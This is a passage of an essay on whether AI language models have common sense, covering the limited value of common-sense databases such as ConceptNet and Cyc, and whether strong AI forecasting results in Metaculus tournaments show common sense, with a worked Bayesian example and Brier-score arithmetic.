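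Little direct evidence exists on whether adding one of these databases would improve the leading models of 2026, and the indirect evidence mostly suggests it wouldn't. If Wu and colleagues are right that models usually have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it, another copy of the same facts won't add anything new. An entry could still work as a reminder. For example, a program might add a note to the car-wash question saying that a car must be present to be washed. But to choose that note from millions, the program would have to recognize what the question depends on, which the model failed to do. GLM-5.1's tendency to identify a problem and continue anyway suggests that even a good reminder might not be enough.

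Written knowledge helps more when the model couldn't have learned it already. In the Freeciv experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol made much better forecasts after it received tools and a manual for the modified game. A company could get a similar benefit from a database of its own products and procedures. But this is specialist knowledge, almost the opposite of the universally shared facts that Lenat's staff and ConceptNet's volunteers wrote down.

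Common-sense databases have remained useful to researchers for training and testing models, even if the models never consult them afterward. Choi's team used one to train a language model, and Tang notes that the questions in CommonsenseQA, a well-known test, were based on ConceptNet.

### Forecasting without experience of life

Robert de Neufville, who writes Telling the Future, thinks that AI forecasters can use research and base rates in place of much of the unspoken knowledge that people get from living. For example, an experienced forecaster may feel that a government won't let bread prices rise just before an election, while a language model can look up what hundreds of governments did in the same position.

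This seems right for events with many precedents. But someone still has to decide which precedents are relevant. A government that controls the flour mills is in a different position from one that doesn't, and a model that ignores this will calculate an exact base rate from the wrong cases. There is also no base rate to find for something that has never happened. Language models may have learned enough everyday knowledge from text to make most of these choices well, so their success doesn't show that forecasting can be done without common sense.

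Accurate forecasts are fairly weak evidence of common sense, because a system with poor common sense could also make them by doing excellent research. Evidence strongly supports a claim only when we would be much less likely to see it if the claim were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with good common sense has an 80% chance of matching the superforecasters, and a system with poor common sense but excellent research has a 60% chance. Someone who thought the two kinds of system equally likely should raise their probability of good common sense only from 50% to 57% after seeing a system succeed. The Winograd researchers mistakenly assumed that a system with poor common sense would have almost no chance of passing their test.

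Forecasting is a better test than the Winograd sentences in some respects. The questions cover many subjects, and a model can't have memorized outcomes that haven't happened yet. A system with no knowledge of how voters, companies or armies behave would probably choose poor sources and misread them. Good results therefore suggest that a model can use a lot of knowledge about public affairs. They are much weaker evidence that it can handle everyday practical details, such as the need to bring the car.

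In early 2026, most of the models tested in the weeks after the car-wash question appeared got it wrong, while the best bots in that spring's Metaculus tournament scored close to the human professionals. The bots also had search tools and elaborate scaffolds, but they used language models from about the same period.

Average scores can also hide absurd mistakes. If a forecaster gives a 95% chance to something that any adult would see is impossible, the Brier score for that question is about 0.90. Over 100 questions, that one mistake adds only 0.009 to the average. Many systems also combine several forecasts, which reduces the effect of an occasional blunder.

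De Neufville writes that AI forecasters still sometimes apply probability incorrectly, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections that other forecasters would make. Human forecasters do all these things too, and he expects AI to improve. He thinks the harder problem is making forecasts useful, since decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. Common sense may matter more for that kind of advice, because an adviser's good average record doesn't help a minister who follows one absurd recommendation.
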